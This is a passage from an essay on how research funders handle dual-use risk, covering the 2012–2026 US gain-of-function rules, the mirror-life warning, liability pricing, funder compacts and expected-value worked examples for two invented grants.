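### What a funder could learn from its own grantees

A funder could easily collect most of the missing information about people. Before deciding on an application, it could ask everyone whose salary the grant would pay what they expect to do if the application is rejected, and what other job offers they have. It could then record each person's employer and actual role after one, three and five years. For people who don't reply, public profiles will usually give at least the employer. The records should separate safety teams at AI companies from capabilities teams, and work on dangerous pathogens from other biology, because an employer's name often doesn't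 show the difference.

The funder should keep the same records for applicants it nearly funded. If it scores applications, it could then compare people just above its threshold with people just below it, as Ganguli did with the Soros grants.

Small funders will find it hard to get a clear answer alone. Suppose that a share *p*₁ of unfunded applicants and a share *p*₂ of funded ones go into harmful work. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly this many people in each group:

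*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If grants doubled the share from 4% to 8%, *n* would be about 550. That is more people than MATS had trained in its first four years, so funders would have to pool their records. Detecting a smaller effect would take even more people, and funders could learn little from a sample of this size about the rare person who founds an influential company. A funder would do better to write a short history of each such case and ask what it knew about the person when it made the grant.

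## The rules funders use for dual-use risk

A funder who can't estimate the danger of Application B, the list of mutations that let influenza escape vaccines, still has to decide whether to pay for it. Most funders rely on a rule. They can refuse a whole category of research or send each doubtful project to reviewers. Some academics have proposed charging researchers for the harm their work might do. Funders can also agree to screen projects or not to fund certain work.

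| Rule | Who judges the danger | Where it works best | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a category | Whoever defines the category | Dangerous work that is easy to recognise and has few benefits | Useful projects that happen to fit the definition |
| Case-by-case review | Expert reviewers | Work whose danger depends on the details | Delay, paperwork and reviewers' mistakes |
| Charge for expected harm | Insurers or official risk assessors | Accidents with a known rate | A nearly arbitrary price when nobody knows the rate |
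| Agreement among funders | The funders | Work that only a few funders would pay for | Little effect on anyone who doesn't join |

Most of the experience is with bans and reviews, and the US government has tried several versions of both.

### US rules from 2012 to 2025

The American rules grew out of the ferret experiments with H5N1 bird flu. In 2012, the government told its agencies to review research on 15 listed pathogens and toxins if it involved any of seven kinds of experiment. A 2014 policy made universities responsible for part of this review. In October 2014, officials also paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses while they decided how to handle such research.

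The pause ended in December 2017, when the US health department adopted a special review for projects likely to create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. Only a handful of projects ever went through this review. Klotz and Koblentz, who belong to an arms-control group's panel of scientists, thought the review's principles were reasonable but wanted a stronger process.

After the Covid pandemic, the government merged its rules into a single policy, published in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more experiments would need special review, though fewer than under a proposal from the year before. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had supported the 2014 pause, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was much clearer than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public would learn so little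 about the risky projects.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to replace it and to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. According to Reason (2025), the NIH stopped considering new grants for such work two days later and announced in June that it would suspend existing ones. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and long-standing critic of the research, called the order a "major step". Other critics were disappointed that it didn't ban the funding at once. The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, but they took more than a year.

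The early rules relied on lists because a researcher can easily check whether a virus is on one. But a laboratory can make an unlisted virus dangerous, and officials revise lists slowly. Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that policy seldom moves as quickly as science and that oversight needs to be flexible. The 2026 policy drops the list, which makes it more flexible but much harder to apply.

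### What the July 2026 policy bans

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) combines a ban with a review. Officials dated it 20 July and released it on 28 July. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the main change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the possible consequences of the research. It applies to any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can cause harm, and it covers seven outcomes:

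- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms
- weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

In addition to one of these outcomes, the work must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that disrupts the health system or heavy losses in farming. Officials included information hazards among these consequences, so in principle a dangerous publication also counts.

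The policy treats a project according to how likely the outcome is. If the researchers are trying to produce it, do produce it, or run a substantial risk of doing so, no federal agency may fund the work. If experts would expect it only with a "non-trivial likelihood", the project counts as potentially dangerous and goes to review. An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely neither bars funding nor triggers a review. The policy gives no percentages, so sensible people could easily classify the same experiment differently.

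Separate rules cover work abroad. Agencies can't fund life sciences research in countries the government considers a concern, or by people and institutions of concern outside the United States. If research in other countries could pose a threat, agencies have to check that the laboratory meets American safety standards.

### How the review works

Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher must decide whether the project might fall under the policy and sign a declaration. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the university write a first analysis of the risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences and no stake in the project. The U.S. government encourages universities to add local residents but doesn't require it.

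If an agency then wants to fund the project, the researcher and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan must change the experiments so that they won't produce a banned outcome. A team can't meet this requirement by doing the same experiment in a better laboratory, which is roughly what Ron Fouchier argued for when he defended his ferret work by listing his precautions.

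The plan goes to a single government-wide board, which should advise the agency within 90 days where practicable. Its members will include officials and specialists in subjects from microbiology to law enforcement. Senior officials can ask for a faster review, which should take no more than 30 days, in a public health or agricultural emergency or when national security depends on the work. The agency makes the final decision.

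The board is meant to fix an obvious weakness in letting funders review projects they already want to support. However, the funding agencies set it up, so its independence will depend on whom they appoint. It must name its members and publish a yearly report on its recommendations, leaving out anything sensitive. These requirements partly answer Lipsitch's complaint about the 2024 rules.

Researchers must also keep checking their work after they are funded. If an experiment unexpectedly produces something that may meet the definition of banned research, they must stop at once and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours. This rule is the most useful part of the policy for any funder to copy, because many dangerous results are unexpected.

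### Declarations, audits and penalties

Most projects will never reach the board because their researchers will declare that the policy doesn't apply, so the system depends on those declarations being accurate. The agency checks declarations for projects it is considering funding, and the board may audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative declarations each year.

If the board audited 25% of negative declarations, a laboratory that made one false declaration a year for five years would have about a 76% chance of having at least one of them audited. If the board audited only 1%, the chance would be about 5%. The policy allows either rate because it sets a maximum but no minimum. Auditing 25% would also take a lot of work. If agencies received 10,000 negative declarations a year (an invented figure), the board would have to audit about ten every working day.

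If a laboratory breaks the rules, an agency can cancel its current grants and bar it from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The agency can also treat a researcher's violation as the university's. Grant recipients must agree that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times what a false statement cost it and lets whistleblowers sue for a share.

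A researcher can lose funding for failing to recognise dangerous work as well as for lying about it. Universities will probably respond by declaring anything doubtful, which would fill the board's queue with harmless projects. Researchers can avoid both the queue and the penalties by changing subject. This is the lure effect in reverse, and it will affect careful researchers most, since careless ones may not notice that their work could be dangerous.

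### Application B under the policy

B's team could work out its list in three ways, and the policy appears to treat each of them differently.

Suppose the team grows influenza viruses that escape the immunity from current vaccines. It would be trying to produce one of the seven outcomes, so federal agencies probably couldn't fund the work. The team could reply that it is helping to update a vaccine. The policy doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products, and according to a footnote, the benefit of new medical countermeasures should be weighed against the harm. But the policy doesn't specify how large the benefit must be to exempt a project that otherwise fits the ban.

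If the team uses only harmless fragments of the virus, the project might fall outside the policy, because the definition of a biological agent includes components of a microorganism only if they can cause harm. A cautious university might still send the project for review because of what people could learn from the list.

Finally, suppose the team predicts the mutations with a computer model and never touches a virus. The policy exempts purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country or person of concern. Review starts only when someone proposes to make what the computer has designed. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government will set up a group to watch developments in AI and biology but isn't banning the use of AI in hazardous projects.

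All three versions could produce the same list. Treating them differently makes sense if the main danger is an accident, because nothing can escape from a computer model, but it makes much less sense if the main danger is that an attacker will read the results. A practical reason for the exemption is that much of ordinary biology now involves computer models, and no board could review it all. But as these models improve, more of the information hazard will come from exempt research.

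### Criticism from both sides

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the agency's director welcomed the policy as the first explicit prohibition on this kind of research. The argument for a ban is that some experiments aren't worth doing under any conditions, and that reviewers who weigh each case will eventually let one through. Researchers are good at describing benefits, and reviewers usually come from the same field.

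Many infectious disease researchers think the ban will do harm. The American Society for Microbiology said that the policy defines its categories too broadly and would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe laboratories and training instead. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports the same worry about preparedness. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) that she thought officials meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease.

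The paused projects give these critics some support. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 are still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause the kind of sudden pandemic people feared from the ferret experiments. But a study of how it becomes drug-resistant could still fit the definition. Officials have also stopped some antibody research that critics say has no direct connection to a pathogen.

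Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, isn't satisfied either. He told SEJ that the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials apply it. Experts had similarly complained that the 2025 order's wording was vague and could stop studies with high benefits and little risk, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

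The strongest objection to the ban is that it is vague, which matters to people on both sides. A lenient board could read the footnote on medical countermeasures so broadly that the ban would prohibit almost nothing, while a strict board could stop half of vaccine research. Until the board has decided some cases and published its reasons, researchers can only guess how it will rule, and the five-year penalty encourages them to guess cautiously.

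### What has taken effect since November

CIDRAP and Infection Control Today both reported that the policy would take effect in mid-November 2026. The policy text sets several deadlines, which run from 20 July.

| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 (90 days) | The review board |
| 17 November 2026 (120 days) | Agencies' guidance to universities, and the list of foreign institutions and individuals of concern |
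| 16 January 2027 (180 days) | University review committees, staff training and new grant terms |

The policy also gives agencies conflicting deadlines for issuing their guidance, 120 days in one passage and 180 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline, which fell in mid-November. Universities have until January to set up the committees that will use the guidance.

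Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for its researchers, still had the policy under future changes as of its latest entry, dated 16 November. The guidance was due the next day, so the list doesn't show whether the agencies met the deadline.

In practice, the ban took effect before the review was ready. The NIH has refused new grants for this work since May 2025, and it stated in July 2026 that the projects it had flagged would stay paused until its own requirements were in place. A review takes longer to set up because it needs a board, a committee at every university and a set of forms, while a refusal needs only a letter. Projects that would eventually pass review have therefore been held up for as long as a year and a half, along with those that would fail. A funder that plans to combine a ban with a review should set up the review before it starts refusing projects.

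### Private money

The ban applies only to federal money. It doesn't make privately funded work illegal, according to the CITI Program, which trains research staff. The U.S. government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require a new law, and it has asked a group of officials to look at the options.

The rules also cover some privately funded projects. A university that takes any federal life sciences money must check all its life sciences research against the definitions, whoever pays for it, and report the dangerous projects once a year. An institute that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, with a warning that failing to do so may count against it if it ever applies for federal funding. Few American universities could manage without federal grants, so the reporting rule applies widely, but a yearly report may arrive after the experiment has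 finished.

The United States has a similar gap in its rules on made-to-order DNA. From July 2027, NIH-funded researchers will have to buy from suppliers that follow the new screening rules, according to Harvard Medical School. A private company could still order from a supplier that doesn't. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close this gap and that the text of a suitable law already exists.

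Foundations may now receive more applications like B, from teams that can no longer get federal money. Some will be useful projects that an overbroad definition excluded, and others will be projects that the government rejected for good reason. This is the adverse selection that Linch Zhang described at the Long-Term Future Fund. A foundation should ask such a team for the declaration and the risk analysis that its university prepared, since reading them would take very little time.

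### Stanford's review of AI research

Reviews can be much lighter than the federal one. In 2020, Stanford University began to require an ethics statement from applicants to one of its AI grant programmes. Michael Bernstein and colleagues described the first year in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). Universities already had boards to protect participants in experiments, but these boards generally don't consider how the results might affect everyone else.

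Before a programme released money to the projects it had chosen, each team wrote a short statement of the risks its work posed to society and what it would do about them, and a panel of faculty from several disciplines reviewed it. The panel either accepted the statement or discussed changes with the team, with the aim of improving projects rather than selecting them.

It reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. The problems it raised most often were harm to minority groups, failure to involve the people a system would affect, dual use, and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% thought the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The survey was small, so the true value of the 58% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%.

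These are good figures for a procedure that requires so little. They show that researchers will think about misuse if their funding depends on it, and that many will change their plans. We can't tell from them whether any harm was avoided, because nobody compared these projects with similar ones that skipped the review. Researchers may also like a review partly because it seldom stops them from doing what they wanted.

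The timing was clever because the teams had already won on scientific merit, so they had less reason to hide risks than applicants who were still competing. For Application A, a panel might have asked whether tools for reading an AI model's internal activity would help companies build stronger models. The team could then have promised to release the finished lie detector but withhold some of the tools. It couldn't have listed risks it hadn't yet discovered, so a funder would need to ask again halfway through the project.

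### Making researchers pay for expected harm

Reviewers find it hard to compare a small chance of disaster with the value of new knowledge. In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Andrew Snyder-Beattie observed that the official study of gain-of-function research had quantified the risks but could describe the benefits only in words. They proposed a scheme that avoids the comparison by requiring estimates of only the risks.

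Someone estimates the harm that a project can be expected to cause, converts it into money and adds it to the project's budget:

full cost = ordinary cost + (chance of disaster × cost of the disaster)

Funders then judge the application as they would any other, except that a dangerous project now costs more. Scientists still decide which research is scientifically worthwhile, risk experts estimate the danger, and the public has a say in how much value to place on a life. Laboratories have a reason to look for safer methods because they pay less if they find one.

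The invented one-in-a-million chance that B leads to a pandemic implied between 20 and 1,600 expected deaths. At $5,000 a life, roughly what it costs to save one from malaria, the charge would be between $100,000 and $8 million. B's full cost would then be between $400,000 and $8.3 million, and the funder would ask whether the mutation list was worth that. But US agencies value a life at more than $10 million when they assess regulations. At $10 million a life, the charge would start at $200 million, and the funder would reject B.

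The paper suggests two ways to set the price. A public body could commission a risk assessment and charge accordingly, or the law could require laboratories to buy liability insurance and leave the estimate to insurers. Unlike the members of a review committee, insurers would lose money if their estimates were wrong, so they would want to know which laboratories had careless staff or old equipment.

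The main objection is that insurers can't price this risk. They set premiums from past claims, and no laboratory has faced a claim for a pandemic. When experts' estimates of the accident risk differ by a factor of millions, an insurer has no obvious figure to start from, so it would probably charge an enormous premium or refuse cover. If cover were compulsory, a refusal would in effect ban the research without a vote.

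Insurers could also charge too little. If an insurer has $10 billion and a pandemic does $5 trillion of damage, the insurer would go bankrupt after covering 0.2% of it, so it has no reason to charge for the other 99.8%. Nuclear power has the same problem. Since 1957, American law has required nuclear operators to carry insurance while limiting what they would owe after an accident, which leaves part of the worst risk with the public.

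Liability also requires proof of who caused the harm. Nobody has established whether a laboratory caused the 1977 influenza epidemic, and it would be even harder to prove that an attacker had relied on B's list. Insurance therefore suits accidents better than misuse. It doesn't suit capabilities externalities at all, because nobody could show a court how much one grant sped up the arrival of powerful AI.

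A charge set by a public body avoids the bankruptcy problem but not the problem of missing data. It might still help compare versions of the same project, since that doesn't require knowing the original risk. A funder could turn this into a rule of thumb, without involving an insurer, by paying for the safer version unless the team can show that the riskier one would produce a much better result.

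### Agreements among funders

Funders can also address misuse risk without laws or financial charges. In Britain, the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust issued a joint policy on misuse in 2005. They added a question to their application forms about whether the research could be misused. They told outside referees to look out for this risk and gave their committees a procedure for cases that raised concern. They also added misuse to their guidelines on good research practice.

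The British funders preferred to rely on scientists' own judgement instead of a list of pathogens or a separate board. This approach costs almost nothing and, unlike the American ban, covers charitable as well as public money. But an applicant who hasn't thought of a danger will answer no on the form, and a referee who spends ten minutes reading the answer may not think of it either. The form therefore works best for risks that the research community already recognises.

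The Bio Funders Compact takes a similar approach across a wider group of funders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, helped set it up. Funders that sign it agree to consider biosafety and biosecurity when they decide which life sciences projects to support. Small foundations may benefit most, because few of them employ anyone who could assess a project like B, and with a shared standard they do not each have to write their own.

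Nobody can fine a funder that signs such an agreement and then ignores it. The funders most willing to join were probably careful already, so a long list of members may overstate the agreement's effect. A better test would be whether any member has changed or refused a grant because of it. An agreement that covers nine funders out of ten may still achieve little if the tenth will pay for anything, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse.

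An agreement can do more if its members also tell one another which applications worried them. Applicants would have to consent to this on the form.

### The case of mirror life

The clearest example of funders changing their minds together concerns mirror bacteria, which don't yet exist. Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

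Scientists had good reasons to be interested in mirror cells. The body's enzymes can't easily break down mirror-image molecules, so these could make long-lasting drugs, and a mirror cell might manufacture them cheaply. Building one would also teach scientists about what life requires. Funders, including the US National Science Foundation, supported early steps towards a mirror cell. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was among the researchers who had made building one a goal.

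In December 2024, Adamala and 37 other scientists published a warning, *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or destroy a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. If it could find enough nutrients that have no handedness, it might spread through people, animals, plants and soil with little to stop it.

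The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try to create one and that funders announce they wouldn't pay for such work. They didn't object to research on individual mirror-image molecules, which chemists can make without a living cell. Some funders then refused to fund further work towards mirror organisms. In July 2026, the US government banned federal money for creating them.

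None of the earlier American rules would have helped much with mirror bacteria. They weren't on the 2012 list, and a reviewer who looked at any single step, such as making a mirror-image enzyme, would have found nothing dangerous about it. The danger was in the bacterium the steps were leading to, which specialists recognized after spending many months thinking about the goal as a whole.

The warning about mirror cells was persuasive partly because some of its authors were giving up their own plans. They had nothing obvious to gain, unlike most people who argue about gain-of-function research. The warning also came before any company had a product to protect or a large group of laboratories depended on the funding. An agreement would have been far harder to reach if a mirror cell had already been making a profitable drug.

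Voluntary action came before the government's ban, and it could cover private money and other countries, which the ban can't. The ban's advantage is that a new agency director can't quietly abandon it. But it rests on a six-word footnote, and the policy doesn't define which steps towards a mirror organism count as trying to create one. Designing a mirror genome on a computer appears to be exempt. According to 虎嗅网, no government has yet passed a law against this research, and scientists disagree about whether to ban it now.

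A ban on creating mirror organisms gives up little, because the category is narrow. The work is easy to recognise, nobody needs it urgently, and chemistry can supply some of the same benefits. The same isn't true of most of the seven outcomes in the American policy, because ordinary research on vaccines and drug resistance comes close to them.

### Conditions in a grant agreement

A funder can attach conditions to its own money without a government or a compact. The simplest condition is staged payment. B's funder could first pay $50,000 for the team to test its method on an old influenza strain whose escape mutations are already public, and to ask vaccine manufacturers what they would do with a new list. If the method fails or the manufacturers aren't interested, the funder keeps $250,000 and nobody has created a new hazard. Staging would also suit A, with the cheap test on more AI models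 as the first stage.

The funder can also use the agreement to limit the list to manufacturers until an updated vaccine is ready, and let the team publish the general method later. The plans that the American policy requires can include similar safeguards, such as better computer security, limits on who can enter the laboratory, and notice to journals before the team submits a paper. The policy only suggests that journals consider extra checks of their own.

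Many universities refuse to let a sponsor forbid publication, because they can lose an exemption from American export rules if they agree. The exemption covers basic research that scientists intend to share freely. Universities often accept a short delay while a sponsor reads the paper. B's funder should talk to the university's research office before relying on a promise from the team. If the university won't agree to the funder's terms, a vaccine manufacturer or a specialised institute may be a better place for the work.

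Secrecy can also harm researchers' careers. A postdoctoral researcher who can't publish for three years may not get another job. The funder could let the team publish its results on the old strain straight away, so that junior staff have something to show employers.

Once the team has its list, the funder can only withhold money it hasn't yet paid. Withholding the last $60,000 won't stop someone from publishing a paper they expect to make their career. Conditions are therefore most useful early, when they make the team think through the problem and show the funder which applicants object to reasonable precautions.

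The funder should also make it easier for the team to report bad news. If a surprising result would end the project and everyone's salary, the team has a reason to decide that the result isn't that surprising. The agreement could require the team to stop and report within a day, as the federal policy does, but guarantee salaries for three months while outside experts review the result. If B runs for two years, the guarantee would cost at most $37,500.

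## Working both considerations into one decision

A funder can put everything a grant does into one sum:

net value = direct value + field-building value − expected harm ± lure effect − cost

Each term, including the harm, counts only what the grant adds, and each effect belongs in only one term. For example, if one of Application A's students later joins a company racing to build stronger AI, the funder should record that as a lure effect and not count the student toward field-building value.

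The cost term represents the good the money could have done elsewhere. The calculations below set it equal to the price of the grant, which assumes that the funder's next-best grant does a dollar of good for every dollar spent. All the figures for A and B are invented to show how the terms combine, and a real funder would have to replace them all.

### Is A worth $300,000?

Suppose a working lie detector would be worth $2 million. A 5% chance of one is then worth $100,000, a third of what A costs. The grant also trains two people. If 40% of such trainees stay in AI safety, and each one who stays is worth $300,000, the field-building value is

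2 × 0.4 × $300,000 = $240,000

Together the two terms come to $340,000, so A is worth funding by $40,000. But if half of those who stay would have entered the field anyway, the grant adds only $120,000 of field-building value. The total falls to $220,000, and A loses $80,000.

Smaller changes would also reverse the decision. At a 3% chance of success, A only breaks even, and reviewers probably can't tell 3% from 5%. Its net value is also negative if even one in five of those who stay would have come without the grant. The $300,000 is the weakest figure, because nobody has measured how much one more researcher reduces the danger from AI.

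That matters less when the funder compares A with another way of adding people, because both estimates use the same unknown figure. If spending the same money on short stipends added four people to the field, they would be worth $1.2 million at the same rate. For A to match that, each trainee who stayed would have to be worth about $1.4 million. A funder who believes these numbers should pay for the stipends, even though A passes the test on its own.

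### How much risk B can carry

B's advisers gave it an 80% chance of producing its list. If there is a 50% chance that manufacturers then use the list to make a better vaccine, the chance of a benefit is 40%. With the benefit also set at $2 million, B's direct value is $800,000, or $500,000 after subtracting the cost. Virology is a large field, so B's field-building value can stay at zero for now.

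The grant also adds an unknown chance of a disaster that does $10 billion of harm. When nobody can estimate a term, *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) recommends break-even analysis, which means working out how large the term would have to be to change the decision. One of its examples is a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. The rule's measurable benefits fell at least $200 million short of its costs, but the Department of Transportation went ahead because of benefits it couldn't price, such as sparing parents the anguish of having killed their own children. Break-even analysis lets officials see that those benefits would have to be worth at least $200 million to justify the rule.

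Grant B breaks even if the chance of the $10 billion harm is 1 in 20,000, which is $500,000 divided by $10 billion. At 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $100,000 and B's net expected value is $400,000. At 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $1 million and B's net expected value is −$500,000.

The funder now has the easier task of judging whether the true chance is above or below 1 in 20,000. Sunstein suggests looking for upper and lower bounds, or for a similar case that someone has already assessed. If B's team meant to grow viruses as dangerous as the ferret strains, the 2014 estimate of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per laboratory-year would be entirely above the break-even point, and the funder could refuse the grant without choosing a figure. No such comparison exists for misuse of a list, so Sunstein would have the funder write down what information is missing and what would have to be true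 for the grant to be worth making.

The size of the disaster matters as much as its probability. Ten billion dollars is a low estimate of the harm from a pandemic. If the harm were $5 trillion, B would break even at a probability of 1 in 10 million.

A lure effect changes these results a little. If it is worth $100,000 in either direction, B gains between $300,000 and $500,000 at the lower risk and loses between $400,000 and $600,000 at the higher one. The effect changes the decision only if the chance of disaster is between about 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 17,000. Outside that range, the funder needn't spend much time on it.

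Conditions on the grant can matter much more. Suppose that restricting the list to manufacturers and adding security costs $50,000 and loses a tenth of the benefit, but cuts the expected harm by 80%. At the higher risk, the sum becomes

$720,000 − $200,000 − $350,000 = $170,000

and a loss of half a million dollars has turned into a gain.

| Chance of a $10 billion harm | B without conditions | B with conditions |
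|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | +$400,000 | +$350,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | $0 | +$270,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −$500,000 | +$170,000 |

The conditions are worth their cost only if the risk is at least about 1 in 62,000. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, they must also cut the harm by at least 63% for B to break even.

The funder should also compare B with safer research. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* points out that most proposals that could advance science go unfunded, often because a funder sees a safer or more promising way to reach the same goal. It gives universal flu vaccines and new antiviral drugs as examples. Suppose a universal vaccine project also costs $300,000, has a 30% chance of the same $2 million benefit, and carries no risk of disaster. Its expected net gain is $300,000. B without conditions beats it only if B's risk of disaster is below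 1 in 50,000, a much stricter test than breaking even.

### When the field itself is close to harm

When a field's ordinary projects are dangerous, grantmakers can't assess field-building value and expected harm separately, as we have so far, because the people a grant brings into the field will go on to do more of those projects.

Suppose B trains two people on the same terms as A, so that its field-building value also appears to be $240,000. Each person who stays later runs three projects like B. If each project carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of the $10 billion disaster, the expected harm from these later projects is

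2 × 0.4 × 3 × $100,000 = $240,000

which cancels the whole field-building value. At 1 in 10,000, it is $2.4 million, or ten times the apparent benefit. The conditions in B's grant agreement won't help, because they don't cover what its former students do in other laboratories with other people's money.

The harm can also grow faster than the field. Misuse requires both a dangerous result and somebody able to apply it. If the risk rises with the number of results multiplied by the number of capable people, a programme that doubles both quadruples the risk. Useful discoveries can multiply in the same way, so growth magnifies whichever effect was larger at the start. But new groups may also be less careful than the first ones. *Gain-of-Function Research* calls this "proliferation" and lists it as a separate risk. Even if Ron Fouchier was right about the safety of his own laboratory, his figures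 don't cover the laboratories that follow its example.

A better way to calculate field-building value is therefore

people added × (good each one does − harm each one does)

and the result can be negative. A needs the same correction, though a smaller one. Its $40,000 surplus disappears if each trainee who stays does $50,000 of harm by helping companies build stronger AI.

Some growth makes a dangerous field safer. For example, a biosafety engineer who joins a virology laboratory probably prevents more accidents than they cause. A funder can also separate the research from the training, by paying B's experienced staff to produce the list under strict conditions while training students on universal vaccines.

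### Why the worst estimate counts most

Suppose B's funder asks four advisers to estimate the chance of disaster. Three say 1 in 100,000 and the fourth says 1 in 1,000. The first three put the risk well below B's break-even point, so a majority vote would favour funding it. But if the funder gives the four estimates equal weight, the average is about 1 in 3,900. The expected harm is then nearly $2.6 million, 97% of it due to the fourth adviser's estimate, and funding B has an expected net loss of more than $2 million.

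In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) warns that when a harm will probably be small but might be enormous, it is a mistake to ask only whether it is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point. He adds that officials are bad at judging which disasters are plausible. For example, they failed to foresee that terrorists would use passenger jets as weapons, or that a tsunami could cause a nuclear meltdown. Years without an accident make them more confident, even though long gaps between accidents are expected when disasters are rare.

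The effect doesn't depend on having one gloomy adviser. When people are unsure of a probability by factors of ten, it is natural to suppose that their errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, then

average = middle estimate × e^(σ²/2)

If the middle estimate is 1 in 100,000 and one standard deviation is a factor of three, the average is 1.8 times the middle estimate, and B still gains about $317,000. With the same middle estimate but a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the average is 14 times the middle estimate, and B loses about $917,000.

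A funder in this position should find out why the fourth adviser disagrees, since asking a fifth for another number would add little. The fourth adviser may have misunderstood the experiment, or may know about a similar mutation that turned out to spread easily.

### When something else works better than a calculation

Some calculations favour choices that many people would refuse even if they trusted every figure. *Gain-of-Function Research* gives an invented example about bird flu. Without the research, there is a 10% chance of a natural pandemic that kills 100 million people, so the expected toll is 10 million deaths. The research might lead to better control measures, but it also creates a 0.06% chance that an enhanced virus kills 2.5 billion. Over all possible outcomes, the expected toll with the research is 9.66 million deaths, which is 340,000 fewer than without it.

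A funder could instead follow the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That funder would refuse, because 2.5 billion deaths are worse than 100 million. This is too cautious, since it leaves out how unlikely the worst outcome is and how much good the funder gives up. But the expected-toll calculation is unreliable too. If the chance of the worst outcome were 0.08% instead of 0.06%, the expected toll would rise by 500,000 and the answer would change, and nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely.

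One compromise is to refuse any project whose chance of catastrophe exceeds a set level, whatever its benefits, though somebody still has to choose the level. In the paper's view, maximising expected value makes most sense for bets that people can repeat and whose losses they can recover from. Project A fits that description because a funder can lose money on many long shots and still come out ahead, but gains from later grants can't offset a pandemic.

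Farquhar and colleagues, who proposed charging research for its expected harm, think fixed rules may be too blunt because more important research justifies more risk. Whether fixed rules do more damage than mistakes in judging individual projects depends on the category of research. Suppose reviewers judge 84% of projects correctly, and a bad project does as much harm as a good one does good. Banning the category is then better than judging each project only if fewer than 16% of projects are good. If a bad project does ten times that much harm, the ban is better unless at least about two-thirds are good. That favours a ban on creating mirror bacteria and case-by-case judgement for most vaccine research.

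A rule is also harder to bend than a risk estimate. A funder could lower B's estimated risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 because the team was likeable. That would improve the result by $900,000, and no evidence would contradict the new estimate.

Other funders can help when they know something the calculation leaves out, such as why the team's last sponsor left. Asking them also guards against the unilateralist's curse. The funder should ask for their estimates before revealing its own, or they may adjust theirs towards it.

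If a small first stage can settle an important unknown, it is usually better than either more arithmetic or another opinion. Half the doubt about B's benefit is whether manufacturers would use the list. Suppose the first $50,000 buys a reliable answer from them. If they say no, the funder stops. If they say yes, B's chance of a benefit rises to 80%, and even at a 1 in 10,000 risk it gains $300,000. With an even chance of each answer, the staged grant is worth

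0.5 × $300,000 − 0.5 × $50,000 = $125,000

compared with a loss of $500,000 if the funder commits everything at the start.

Funding A in stages also helps. Suppose a $10,000 test on more AI models has an even chance of showing that the detector is hopeless, and otherwise raises the detector's chance of success to 10%. If half of the people who stay in the field would have entered it anyway, A breaks even with the test and loses $80,000 without it.

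### The objection to doing this at all

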